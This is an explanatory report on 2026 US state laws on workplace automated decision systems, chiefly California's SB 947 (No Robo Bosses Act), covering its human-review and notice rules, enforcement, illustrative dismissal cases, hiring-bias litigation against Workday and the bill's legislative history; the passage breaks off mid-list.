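# State laws on workplace AI and "robo bosses" passed in 2026

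## How employers use automated systems, and which states acted in 2026

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that turns data about a person into a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision. American employers use these systems to sort job applications, set schedules, measure output and decide whom to discipline or dismiss. In 2026, California, Colorado and Connecticut passed laws on the practice, and a 2024 Illinois law against discriminatory AI took effect. California's No Robo Bosses Act takes its title from "robo boss", the popular name for software that does a manager's work.

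California law already defined an ADS for software in state agencies. That definition covers machine learning, statistical modeling and data analytics as well as artificial intelligence, so an ADS need not resemble a chatbot. It excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. Most of the systems at issue are predictive, meaning they estimate something about a person from patterns in records about other people. Each state has its own term, such as "automated decision-making technology" in Colorado and "automated employment-related decision technology" in Connecticut. The definitions differ too, so one law can cover a tool that another does not.

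### What the software does

*SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the No Robo Bosses Act, includes examples from the UC Berkeley Labor Center. Harver, a hiring platform, gives applicants behavioral and personality tests, scores them on predicted fit and ranks them. The employer can set a minimum score for applicants to advance. WorkTime monitors what office workers do on their computers and converts it into productivity and distraction scores, which managers see on a dashboard or leaderboard.

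Perceptyx combines employee surveys with personnel data to estimate who is likely to leave, and its "Union Vulnerability Index" marks groups or locations where workers may be open to organizing. In hotels, Amadeus HoTSOS assigns housekeepers and maintenance staff their next task and reorders the list as guests check in or make requests. Other systems flag workers for penalties. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to grade drivers' safety, and some drivers lost bonuses because the cameras marked them down when other cars cut them off.

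Hiring tools can have the same measurement problem as the van cameras. The committee's staff recount a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who answered a hiring tool's interview prompt by reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German and still got consistently high scores. Her test shows that a precise-looking score can have little to do with the job, but one reporter's test of one kind of product can't establish an error rate for the industry.

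### Two dismissals

The best-known American case involving software and firing began when a worker at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labor agency, about losing his job. A lawyer for Amazon responded in a letter dated September 4, 2018, which The Verge obtained and published the next year. Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity* quotes the lawyer as writing that Amazon's system tracks each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations", and that it does so "without input from supervisors". CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that about 300 full-time workers at the site, roughly a tenth of the workforce, lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

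The system measured "time off task", the minutes in which a worker scanned no packages, and too much of it triggered a warning. Managers asked workers each day about their absences, such as bathroom breaks, and could stop the warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, according to the lawyer, the system fired the worker.

Amazon denied this, calling it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed its workers. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company added that its outside lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to decide and that it was trying to correct the record with the labor board. It also said that supervisors could override the process. Neither CBS News nor KUOW reported how many warnings and terminations supervisors actually stopped, which would be the most useful number here.

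The dispute depends on a distinction made throughout the new laws, between sole and primary reliance on an automated system. Sole reliance means basing a decision on the system's output alone, with no human judgment. Primary reliance means basing it mainly on the output, with some human involvement. If the lawyer was right, Amazon relied solely on its software. Even if the company was right, it may have relied primarily on it, because a supervisor who can cancel a termination but rarely does leaves most of the decision to the software. California's approach is to require corroboration, meaning that a person must check the output against supporting information before the employer acts on it.

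The second case was a termination that involved no productivity score. Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, was eight months into a three-year contract when his login stopped working. His recruiter had received an email saying his position was terminated, but his manager knew nothing about it. A director told Diallo not to worry and to come back the next day. He did, and lost access to one system after another until two security guards came to his desk and walked him out while his manager and director watched.

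In ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), Diallo attributed his firing to a clerical error. The company had just changed hands. His former manager, whom it had laid off, was supposed to move his record into a new system and extend his contract's end date, but finished only part of the job. When the old date arrived, the system began a termination and sent hundreds of emails, each with an instruction to revoke part of his access. Nobody could find a way to stop it. Diallo missed three weeks of work without pay, and the company had to rehire him as a new employee. He said his colleagues never quite believed the story, and he eventually left.

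California lawmakers heard this case as an argument for regulation, and the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) lists it among the bill author's examples of ADS at work. It is a poor example, because the system acted on a date and did not score or classify anything. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* made a related point, that simple automation and the absence of AI caused the trouble. The case is stronger evidence about what makes human review effective. Diallo's managers knew at once that the dismissal was a mistake, so a human reviewer would have easily caught the error, but this would have helped only if the review came before the system acted or the reviewer had the power to stop it.

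### How common automated management is

The figure California's lawmakers used most comes from *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024). For the study, the polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,273 American workers in July 2024. Forty percent said that an automated system assigned their schedules or tasks at least some of the time. The labor committee's analysis describes this as 40 percent under "automated task management", which is slightly inaccurate because the figure combines automated schedules (34 percent) and automated tasks (32 percent), with many workers reporting both. Electronic monitoring was more common, at 68 percent. The bill's author also pointed to a racial gap, with 63 percent of Black workers, 52 percent of Latino workers and 35 percent of white workers under automated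 management. Hertel-Fernandez attributes such differences to people's occupations and industries.

These are workers' perceptions, and a worker may not know that software set the schedule, or may wrongly suspect that it did. Union members were 82 percent more likely than other workers to report that automated systems regularly assigned schedules and tasks. Hertel-Fernandez could not tell whether union members encountered these systems more often or were just more aware of them, since some union contracts require employers to disclose such tools.

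A larger survey found a similar rate of monitoring. The American Job Quality Survey, for which Gallup and its partners questioned 18,429 adults in early 2025, asked how much employers used technology to monitor work performance. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that some 42 percent of employees said at least a little, and another 17 percent were not sure. The figure for productivity monitoring in the YouGov sample was 37 percent.

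Managers report much higher use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 percent of the managers in the United States said their firm used software for at least one of these purposes. The survey counts software that only records working time, with or without AI, so the 90 percent figure does not show how many firms let an algorithm judge their staff.

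The most dramatic numbers, which need the most caution, come from an online poll of 1,342 managers. Resume Builder, a company in the résumé business, commissioned it from the platform Pollfish in June 2025. Only managers with a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree could take part. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that 65 percent used AI at work, and that 94 percent of those users, or about six in ten of the whole sample, used it for decisions about the people under them. The widely repeated shares, 66 percent using AI for layoffs and 64 percent for terminations, apply only to the AI users. Most of them used a general chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and it is unclear from their answers whether it helped choose who lost their job or only drafted the letter.

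The California Federation of Labor Unions, the bill's sponsor, told legislators that a fifth of these managers "let AI make final decisions without any human input or oversight". In the poll, 5 percent said they did so all the time and 16 percent said they did so often, and nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with the result. The poll is useful evidence that some managers hand personnel decisions to a chatbot, but it is a weak measure of how many American managers do.

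### How a hiring tool discriminates without knowing anyone's race or sex

Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful differences in how an automated system treats or affects people of different race, sex, age, disability or other protected status. It can be unintentional, and it can occur even when the software does not use the protected trait as an input. The standard example is a hiring system that Amazon was developing. By 2015 the company had realized that the system was excluding women, and it later abandoned the project. Its developers had trained the system on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

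To build a hiring tool, a developer takes records of past applicants and marks which ones the employer hired or rated highly. A program then identifies features associated with success. Suppose one is an unbroken work history. The finished tool awards points for it to any new applicant who has one, regardless of sex. But women more often have gaps because they more often stop work to care for children, so a gap becomes what statisticians call a proxy for sex.

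In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for the same job. The tool advances 60 percent of applicants without an employment gap and 20 percent of those with one, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a gap | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, advanced (60%) | 48 | 30 |
| Applicants with a gap | 20 | 50 |
| Of these, advanced (20%) | 4 | 10 |
| All advanced | 52 | 40 |

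A man and a woman with the same work history have the same chance, yet the tool selects 52 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.77. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio under four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would draw attention. A bias audit essentially applies this calculation to a tool's real results. Deleting the work-history field may not fix the problem, since other fields, such as part-time jobs, can carry much of the same information.

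Evidence from real hiring is scarce because vendors and employers hold the data. In the largest recent analysis, Stanford researchers examined 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all sorted by one vendor's algorithm, as LexisNexis (2026) reported. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm's results hurt their group by the standards of federal employment law. These percentages are the share of applications that went to such positions, not the share that the algorithm wrongly rejected.

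The Stanford study examined real applications, and the applicants may have differed in ways other than race. It therefore cannot isolate the effect of perceived race, as an experiment could by sending the tool identical résumés under different names. But the data do record what happened to real people across many employers, and the law on unintended discrimination starts from such outcomes.

### Disparate impact, and who answers for the software

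Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, the applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as a screening score, causes a significant gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In the example above, the employer would have to justify the weight it gives to unbroken work histories. The federal government has retreated from enforcing this doctrine, which leaves more of the enforcement to state law and private lawsuits.

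The employer is the obvious defendant because it made the hiring decision, and buying the tool from a vendor does not excuse it. Elias Kahn, a product manager for employment law at LexisNexis, doubted that employers could safely rely on a vendor's assurance that its product was fair. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, centers on whether the vendor is also liable.

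Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He had applied to companies that used Workday's software, not to Workday itself. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the suit go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as those companies' agent, which would make it subject to the discrimination statutes. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed an age-discrimination collective, a group suit that each member has to join. In June 2026 she kept California-law claims in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

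More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which the company estimates would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features and that each customer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined the collective.

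Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak support for Workday's case, because most applicants to most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, both with the feature on and with it off. That may be impossible here. Workday says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age.

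Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. If Workday defeats the group claims, the theory of vendor liability could survive but be of little use to applicants, because each would have to sue alone, one job at a time.

### The laws of 2026

Before 2026, broad bills on workplace algorithms had mostly failed. Khan and Bernhardt (2025) noted in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* that none of those unions put forward in 2025 became law. California's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. New York City had regulated hiring tools earlier, with Local Law 144 of 2021.

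The next year went differently. Colorado and Connecticut had acted by August, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), and California followed in the autumn, with the dates that SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) gives. Other states may have passed laws that belong with these four, all enacted in 2026:

- Colorado SB 26-189, on notice and explanation of automated decisions, takes effect on January 1, 2027.
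- Connecticut SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, takes effect in stages from October 1, 2026, with its duty to notify applicants and workers starting on October 1, 2027.
- California SB 947, on automated discipline and dismissal, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027.
- California AB 1883, on workplace surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data, which Newsom signed the same day, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

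Two older laws came into force during the year:

- Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment, a law of 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026.
- Texas's general AI statute, a law of 2025 that also reaches discrimination by employers, took effect on January 1, 2026.

Two more bills were partway through their legislatures in mid-2026:

- California SB 951, on 90 days' notice before technology displaces workers, had passed the Senate and was before an Assembly committee on June 10.
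- New York A9581, on yearly reports of jobs gained and lost to AI, had passed both chambers by June 4 and had gone to Governor Kathy Hochul by August.

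## California SB 947: human review before an automated firing

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits California employers from disciplining or firing an employee based solely on software output. An employer that relies mainly on the output must have a person corroborate it and must tell the employee in writing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, DLA Piper, 2026) notes that no other state bans employers from relying solely on software output for these decisions.

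SB 947, enacted as Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026, adds sections 1520 to 1526.7 to the state's Labor Code. Employers must comply from July 1, 2027. Legislators narrowed the bill several times before passing it, and some published descriptions still include duties that are not in the enacted text.

### Who and what the act covers

An employer is anyone who employs a person or controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. This can include a staffing agency and the warehouse that directs the agency's workers. It also includes state agencies, cities, school districts, the California State University and, if its regents agree, the University of California. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an article by a firm that advises employers, points out that there is no minimum number of workers, so small employers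 have the same duties as large ones.

The final text defines an employee as anyone an employer engages or permits to work, which excludes job applicants and genuine independent contractors. Earlier drafts covered contractors. If a delivery platform treats a driver as a contractor, the driver now has no right to human review when the platform closes their account, unless a court or agency finds that the driver is legally an employee.

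The act copies its definition of an ADS from the state's existing law on software in government agencies. Under that definition, the software must assist or replace a discretionary human decision and must materially affect people. A dashboard that converts a warehouse worker's scans into a productivity score easily qualifies. A general chatbot probably qualifies when a manager asks it whom to fire, because its answer is a recommendation, but probably not when the manager only asks it to tidy up the dismissal letter.

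The definition excludes spam filters, calculators, databases, firewalls, antivirus software and "identity and access management tools", which control who can log in or enter a building. The last exclusion means the act probably would not have helped Ibrahim Diallo, because the system in his case mostly revoked his access.

The human review and notice requirements apply only to discipline and termination, so an employer can still let software set schedules, assign tasks or calculate pay without a person checking. The act defines neither "disciplinary" nor "termination". Termination presumably includes layoffs, in which case an employer that chose people for a layoff mainly by their scores would have to corroborate those scores. It is less clear whether the act would cover the delivery drivers who lost bonuses because AI cameras misjudged their driving. The drivers could argue that losing a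 bonus is discipline, but their employer could argue that it is only the result of a pay formula, which the act doesn't require a person to check.

### Three prohibited uses

The act also bans three uses of an ADS outright, and these bans extend beyond discipline and termination.

An employer may not use an ADS to violate labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights laws, or to prevent compliance with them. For example, an employer may not use a scheduling program that leaves no time for a legally required meal break. Such conduct was already illegal, so the ban mainly adds a penalty and another way to enforce those laws. The clause is not limited to employees, so it may also cover hiring tools that illegally discriminate against applicants. If so, it is the only part of the act that affects hiring much.

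The second ban is on inferring an employee's protected status, such as race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, even if the employer never acts on the inference. It has no exception for good purposes, which could cause problems for employers that estimate their employees' race from names and addresses to test another tool for bias. These employers could argue that the estimating program is not an ADS, because nobody uses its output to make decisions about individuals.

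Finally, an employer may not use an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Tobey and colleagues call this provision unique and broadly worded, and the rights it protects are not only employment rights. But the word "and" narrows the provision. An employer that uses a "Union Vulnerability Index" to find the sites where organizing is most likely, then holds anti-union meetings there, has made a prediction but may not have taken adverse action against any particular worker. The March version described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) used "or", so a prediction alone could have been a violation.

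This provision also protects "a worker", which the final text does not define. Elsewhere in the bill, legislators replaced "worker", which had included contractors, with "employee". A contractor could argue that legislators kept "worker" here deliberately, while an employer would say that they missed it.

### How the human review works

Section 1522 bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system for any disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on one must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". Neither requirement applies if the system played only a minor part.

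SB 947 requires more than giving supervisors the power to override an automated firing. SmarterArticles describes the law as codifying the override that Amazon said supervisors had at its Baltimore warehouse, but a supervisor with that power can do nothing and let the termination go through. The act requires corroboration, so someone has to check. The check must also come before the employee learns of the decision. The act doesn't say this directly, but the notice the employer must give when it announces the decision has to confirm that a person has already reviewed it.

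The reviewer can use the data that the system collected or used to produce its output, "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The act lists examples of such information:

- evaluations by supervisors or managers
- personnel files
- the employee's work product
- peer reviews
- witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews

The reviewer may choose among these and does not have to use them all. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to review all of them, which is cautious advice but more than the text requires. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a notice from a human resources consultancy, makes a more serious mistake by stating that the reviewer must verify the decision with information from outside the system. The word "or" allows the reviewer to use only the system's own data. The June version of the bill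 required more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation", a phrase missing from the enacted text.

This is probably the act's biggest weakness. As SmarterArticles put it, the human's job may be to "check a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". A reviewer who goes back to the raw records can still discover that the software added them up wrongly, included a day of approved leave or attached another person's scans to the employee's account. But the reviewer often can't tell from the records whether they measure the right thing. If a camera recorded hard braking, the braking data will confirm it but won't show that another car had cut the driver off.

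The act is also inconsistent about what the reviewer has to corroborate. It refers in one place to "the decision" and in others to "the ADS output". A reviewer can confirm that an employee's score was 78 without considering whether that score is a good reason to fire them. Employers will presumably prefer to corroborate only the output, which is easier, and the notice only has to state that a person "reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output".

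SB 947 sets no requirements for the reviewer's training, seniority or time spent on each review, and the reviewer can be the same supervisor who wants to fire the employee. CDF Labor Law recommends using a trained reviewer and keeping a written record of each review, but the text requires neither.

The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The employer can still dismiss the person for other reasons.

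"Incomplete" could be a very demanding standard, because nearly every score leaves out something relevant. But the rule applies only once a reviewer has concluded that a score is incomplete, which gives employers a reason not to encourage reviewers to look closely. A reviewer who refuses to approve a dismissal might have some protection, since the act bans retaliation against employees who help "in any manner" to enforce it. It is unclear whether a refusal during a routine review counts as enforcement.

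### What the employee finds out

An employer that relied primarily on an ADS must give the employee a post-use notice, meaning a notice given with or after a decision that a system was used to make. It has to arrive when the employer announces the decision, as a separate document in plain language, and in the language that the employer normally uses with its staff. An email or a link is enough. The notice has four parts:

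- a statement that the employer relied primarily on an ADS for the decision
- a statement that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- contact details for a person who can give more information about the decision and about the right to a description of the data
- a statement that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using their rights under the act

The employer doesn't have to include the score, the reason for the decision, the name of the product or the evidence that the reviewer consulted. The act also doesn't require a pre-use notice, as the vetoed 2025 bill would have. Employees may therefore not learn that a system was scoring them until the day they are fired.

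The employee has to ask for more information, and the employer must then provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used, with other people's personal information anonymized. The act gives no deadline. A description is less useful than the data because an employee who learns that the system used "scan times from the last 20 shifts" knows where to look for a mistake but can't find it without seeing the times. It is also unclear whether the employer must reveal the score, because the right covers data that the system used, and the system produced the score.

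To comply with the notice requirement, an employer has to state in writing that software was the main basis for firing someone. An employer that describes the software as one factor among several avoids both the notice and the duty to corroborate, and the employee gets nothing in writing that would prompt them to question the software's role.

### Enforcement and the burden of proof

The Labor Commissioner, who runs the state's labor standards agency, can investigate complaints, issue citations, order temporary relief and file lawsuits. Public prosecutors can also sue. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which is less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage.

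The act doesn't specify whether "violation" means each employee or each missed duty. If an employer fires someone without corroborating the score and fails to send the notice, it might owe $500 if violations are counted by employee, or $1,000 if they are counted by missed duty.

In court, the Commissioner or a prosecutor can ask for more than the penalty, but the sentence that allows this is badly written. It permits "injunctive relief, including punitive damages", although an injunction is an order to do or stop doing something and damages are money. It then refers to "other remedies identified in this section", where the only other monetary remedy is the $500 penalty. The *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026), from the employment law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo, lists damages among the available relief. CDF Labor Law also lists reinstatement. The act doesn't mention reinstatement, so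 any power to order it would have to come from the older Labor Code procedures that the act adopts for the Commissioner. The uncertainty about reinstatement and back pay is a serious defect, because both would matter far more than a $500 penalty to someone who has lost a job.

An employer may not fire, threaten, demote, suspend or otherwise retaliate against an employee who exercises rights under the act, complains to the Commissioner or cooperates with an investigation. This could protect an employee who asks for a description of the data after receiving a warning based on a score. It is less useful to someone who first learns about the system when the employer fires them.

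The act's most helpful provision for enforcement shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Normally the Commissioner would have to prove how much weight a manager gave to a score, which is hard when the employer has all the records and the manager is its main witness. Under section 1526.1, the Commissioner only has to show that the employer used an ADS for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. An employer without records could lose even if a manager exercised judgment. The act does not require employers to document their reviews, but this clause gives them a strong reason to do so.

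The shift applies to claims about sole reliance, missing corroboration or the use of an output that the employer couldn't corroborate, but not to claims about the three prohibited uses or a refusal to describe an employee's data.

It also contains a drafting error. The burden shifts once someone has shown that the employer used an ADS to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Deactivation usually means closing a gig worker's account on an app. The Legislative Counsel's digests of successive versions show that when legislators limited the bill to employees, they removed the word elsewhere, leaving "disciplinary or termination decision", but missed it in this clause. Read literally, the burden would shift when an employer suspends someone but might not when it fires them, even though the act is mainly about firing.

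A court would probably reject this reading. The same sentence ends by requiring the employer to show that it complied "when making the disciplinary or termination decision", which makes little sense unless terminations are included. A court could also treat a firing for poor performance as a form of discipline. The first employer to face such a case could still try this argument, but the legislature could prevent that by changing one word before July 2027.

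### Whether workers can sue

Earlier versions of SB 947 gave workers a private right of action, letting them sue over violations themselves. The digests show that legislators deleted this right and left enforcement to the Commissioner and public prosecutors.

Employees may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets an employee seek civil penalties under the Labor Code on the state's behalf. The suit can include violations against coworkers, and the employees keep part of the penalties.

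In the weeks after Newsom signed the bill, employment lawyers were already warning that workplace software could expose employers to PAGA claims. Soto Garcia, Turnbull and Rosevear (2026) argue in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* that systems for scheduling, timekeeping, productivity monitoring and pay can repeat the same wage-and-hour violation across a whole workforce and generate evidence that plaintiffs can obtain. They advise employers to audit these systems under legal privilege, keep their data and supervise their vendors more closely. Their warning concerns wage-and-hour law, which PAGA plaintiffs already use, and does not settle whether a PAGA plaintiff could also enforce SB 947.

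SB 947 doesn't mention PAGA. Employees can argue that PAGA suits are allowed because the act is part of the Labor Code and carries a civil penalty, which is what PAGA plaintiffs collect. An employer would answer that legislators considered lawsuits by workers and rejected them. But the clause they deleted would have let workers seek damages for their own losses, whereas PAGA plaintiffs would collect a penalty that goes largely to the state. Legislators could have explicitly excluded PAGA suits if they wanted to block them too. The employees' argument therefore seems stronger, though no court has ruled on it.

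The answer could determine how seriously employers take the act. A single $500 penalty would do little to deter a large company, and the Commissioner can't investigate every dismissal. A PAGA suit could combine hundreds of dismissals, and the plaintiffs could use the employer's post-use notices to help count them.

### Exemptions for union contracts and defense work

The act does not apply to parties covered by a collective bargaining agreement that meets three conditions. The agreement must waive the act in clear terms, set wages and other working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The act doesn't define this protection or set a minimum level for it. A union could negotiate strong protection, such as a ban on using productivity scores in discipline, or accept a weak clause in exchange for higher pay. The text gives a court little basis for deciding whether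 the clause is good enough.

The other exemption covers the development of aircraft and of national security, military, space or defense products and services. It applies only if a federal statute, regulation or binding contract requires the ADS or makes it reasonably necessary for compliance. For example, if a federal contract requires a military satellite company to use an automated system to monitor engineers with access to secret designs, the exemption may cover that system, but it would not cover the productivity scores of the company's warehouse staff.

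The original exemption was much broader and could have covered any contractor's obligations to the federal government. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted to exempt systems with national security implications, such as those used for employment decisions about operating aircraft. The replacement covers the *development* of aircraft, so an airline that scores its pilots or mechanics might not qualify. The final text still defines "Federal government" but never uses the term.

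An employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules doesn't have to give similar notices under other state laws, with some exceptions. Businesses subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act must still follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. The exemption also doesn't cover work quotas as defined in the state's warehouse quota law, or other automated standards for working conditions. Cities and counties can adopt ordinances that protect employees at least as well as SB 947 does.

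### One warehouse dismissal under three levels of reliance

Suppose a woman picks orders at a California warehouse in August 2027. The company expects each picker to collect 100 items an hour. Its software averages each picker's rate over the last 20 shifts and recommends firing anyone whose average is below 80% of that target.

The picker handled 90 items an hour on 16 of her shifts. On the other four, a broken conveyor held her to 30. Her score is (16 × 90 + 4 × 30) / 20, or 78, and the software recommends that the company dismiss her.

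| | Sole reliance | Primary reliance | Minor reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The software sends the dismissal and nobody checks it | A manager checks the score, then dismisses her mainly because of it | A supervisor dismisses her for repeated unexplained absences and also sees the score |
| Legal under SB 947? | No | Yes, with corroboration and notice | Yes |
| Required paperwork | None that would make it legal | Post-use notice, and a description of her data if she asks | None |
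| Records the employer will want | None that would help | What the reviewer checked and concluded | Absence records from before the dismissal |
| Possible civil penalty | $500, or $1,500 if each breach counts | $500 for each duty it fails to meet | None, if it can prove the score was minor |

A company that fires a worker based solely on an automated score could face up to $1,500 in penalties, with $500 each for relying only on the score, not having a human corroborate it, and not sending the required notice. Sending the notice anyway wouldn't fix the problem, because the company would have to state falsely that a human had corroborated the score. If it fired 300 people this way, about as many as Amazon's Baltimore warehouse did in roughly a year, the penalties would total between $150,000 and $450,000.

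If the company relies primarily on the score, the outcome depends on how closely the manager checks the data. A manager who only recalculates the average will get 78 again, and the company can then argue that it has corroborated the output with the system's own data. A manager who reads the scans shift by shift will notice four unusually slow days and may check the maintenance log or talk to the picker, either of which would explain them. Without those shifts her score is 90, well above the cutoff. The manager should then conclude that the original score is misleading, and the act bars the company from using it to dismiss her. This protection depends on someone looking into the slow days, which the act does not clearly require.

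If the score played only a minor part, the picker receives no notice and may never know the score existed. If she complains anyway and the Commissioner finds the recommendation in the company's files, that may be enough to show that the company used the software for the decision. The company would then have to prove that the absences were the main reason. Attendance records and a warning from before the software's recommendation would be good evidence, but a memo about her attendance written the following week would not.

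### What "primarily" could mean

Most real dismissals will be less clear than these. Suppose instead that the picker was late twice in August, that the warehouse never fires anyone for being late twice, and that the supervisor claims to have given equal weight to her lateness and her score. It is unclear whether the company relied "primarily" on the software, because the act doesn't define the word and at least three readings are plausible.

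A court could ask which factor weighed most in the supervisor's mind. Under that test, the company did not rely primarily on the software if the court believes the supervisor. The court could instead ask whether the picker would have kept her job without the score. She would have, so under that test the score was decisive and the company needed to corroborate it. A court could also look at what started the process. If nobody had thought of dismissing her until the software recommended it, that would also suggest the company relied primarily on the software.

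The first reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of "primarily", but it is the easiest to evade. A company could tell its supervisors to write down a second reason for every dismissal that the software recommends. The shift in the burden of proof makes this riskier, because the company would have to persuade a court that the second reason was genuine, and the court might doubt that if it saw many similar memos.

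The bill's supporters have sometimes described a broader rule. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a 2026 press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says the bill requires human oversight when employers use these systems "to assist" in firing and discipline. The March version used that standard, so the company would have had to investigate the picker's score even if it relied on the score only slightly. Because legislators replaced "assist" with "primarily", a court is unlikely to read the old rule back into the act.

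The act does not direct the Labor Commissioner to define primary reliance by regulation, so its meaning may depend on the first contested cases. Until then, the safest course for an employer is to treat any dismissal that began with a software recommendation as primary reliance. For each one, the employer would have to conduct a review, issue a short notice, and admit in writing that the software was the main reason.

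## How unions and business groups shaped the California bill

California's law on automated firing was Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. Over the next seven months, legislators removed most of what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to, including several protections that SB 7 had contained. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 30.

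### SB 7 and Newsom's veto

SB 7 emphasized notice far more than the 2026 law does. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), as passed by both chambers that September, would have required employers to tell workers at least 30 days before first using an ADS to make decisions about them. For systems already in use, the deadline was April 1, 2026. The duty covered any decision that materially affected pay, schedules, tasks, training or evaluations, so a restaurant that let software set its shifts would probably have had to notify every waiter. The notice would have had to describe the kinds of data the system used, name its maker and explain any quota it set or measured. Employers would also have had to keep a list of all their systems and tell job applicants if one would be used in hiring.

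SB 7's rules on firing were close to current California law. The bill barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to fire a worker, required a human review when they relied primarily on its output, and required a notice afterward. It also covered independent contractors, gave workers a right to the last 12 months of their data, and barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input to an ADS, but it did not let workers sue.

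Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions were too broad, especially the limit on customer ratings, because ratings can help an employer reward good workers. He said he shared McNerney's concern about firing. But in a passage the Assembly Appropriations Committee reproduces, he argued that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would partly cover the problem, and that the state should see how well they worked before passing a new law.

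The complaint about innocuous tools had some merit, as the restaurant example shows. The argument for waiting was weaker, because the privacy agency's rules also require a notice before use. Those rules are narrower than SB 7, covering only significant decisions by businesses subject to the state's privacy act, but they impose the kind of duty Newsom objected to. He didn't oppose workplace notices in general, either. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that he had also signed SB 294, which requires employers to give every employee a written notice of their workplace rights each year.

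### SB 947 in the legislature

SB 947 dealt with one of Newsom's complaints and ignored another. McNerney dropped the pre-use notice and the notice to job applicants. But he kept the limit on customer ratings, and in several places the new bill was tougher than the one Newsom had vetoed:

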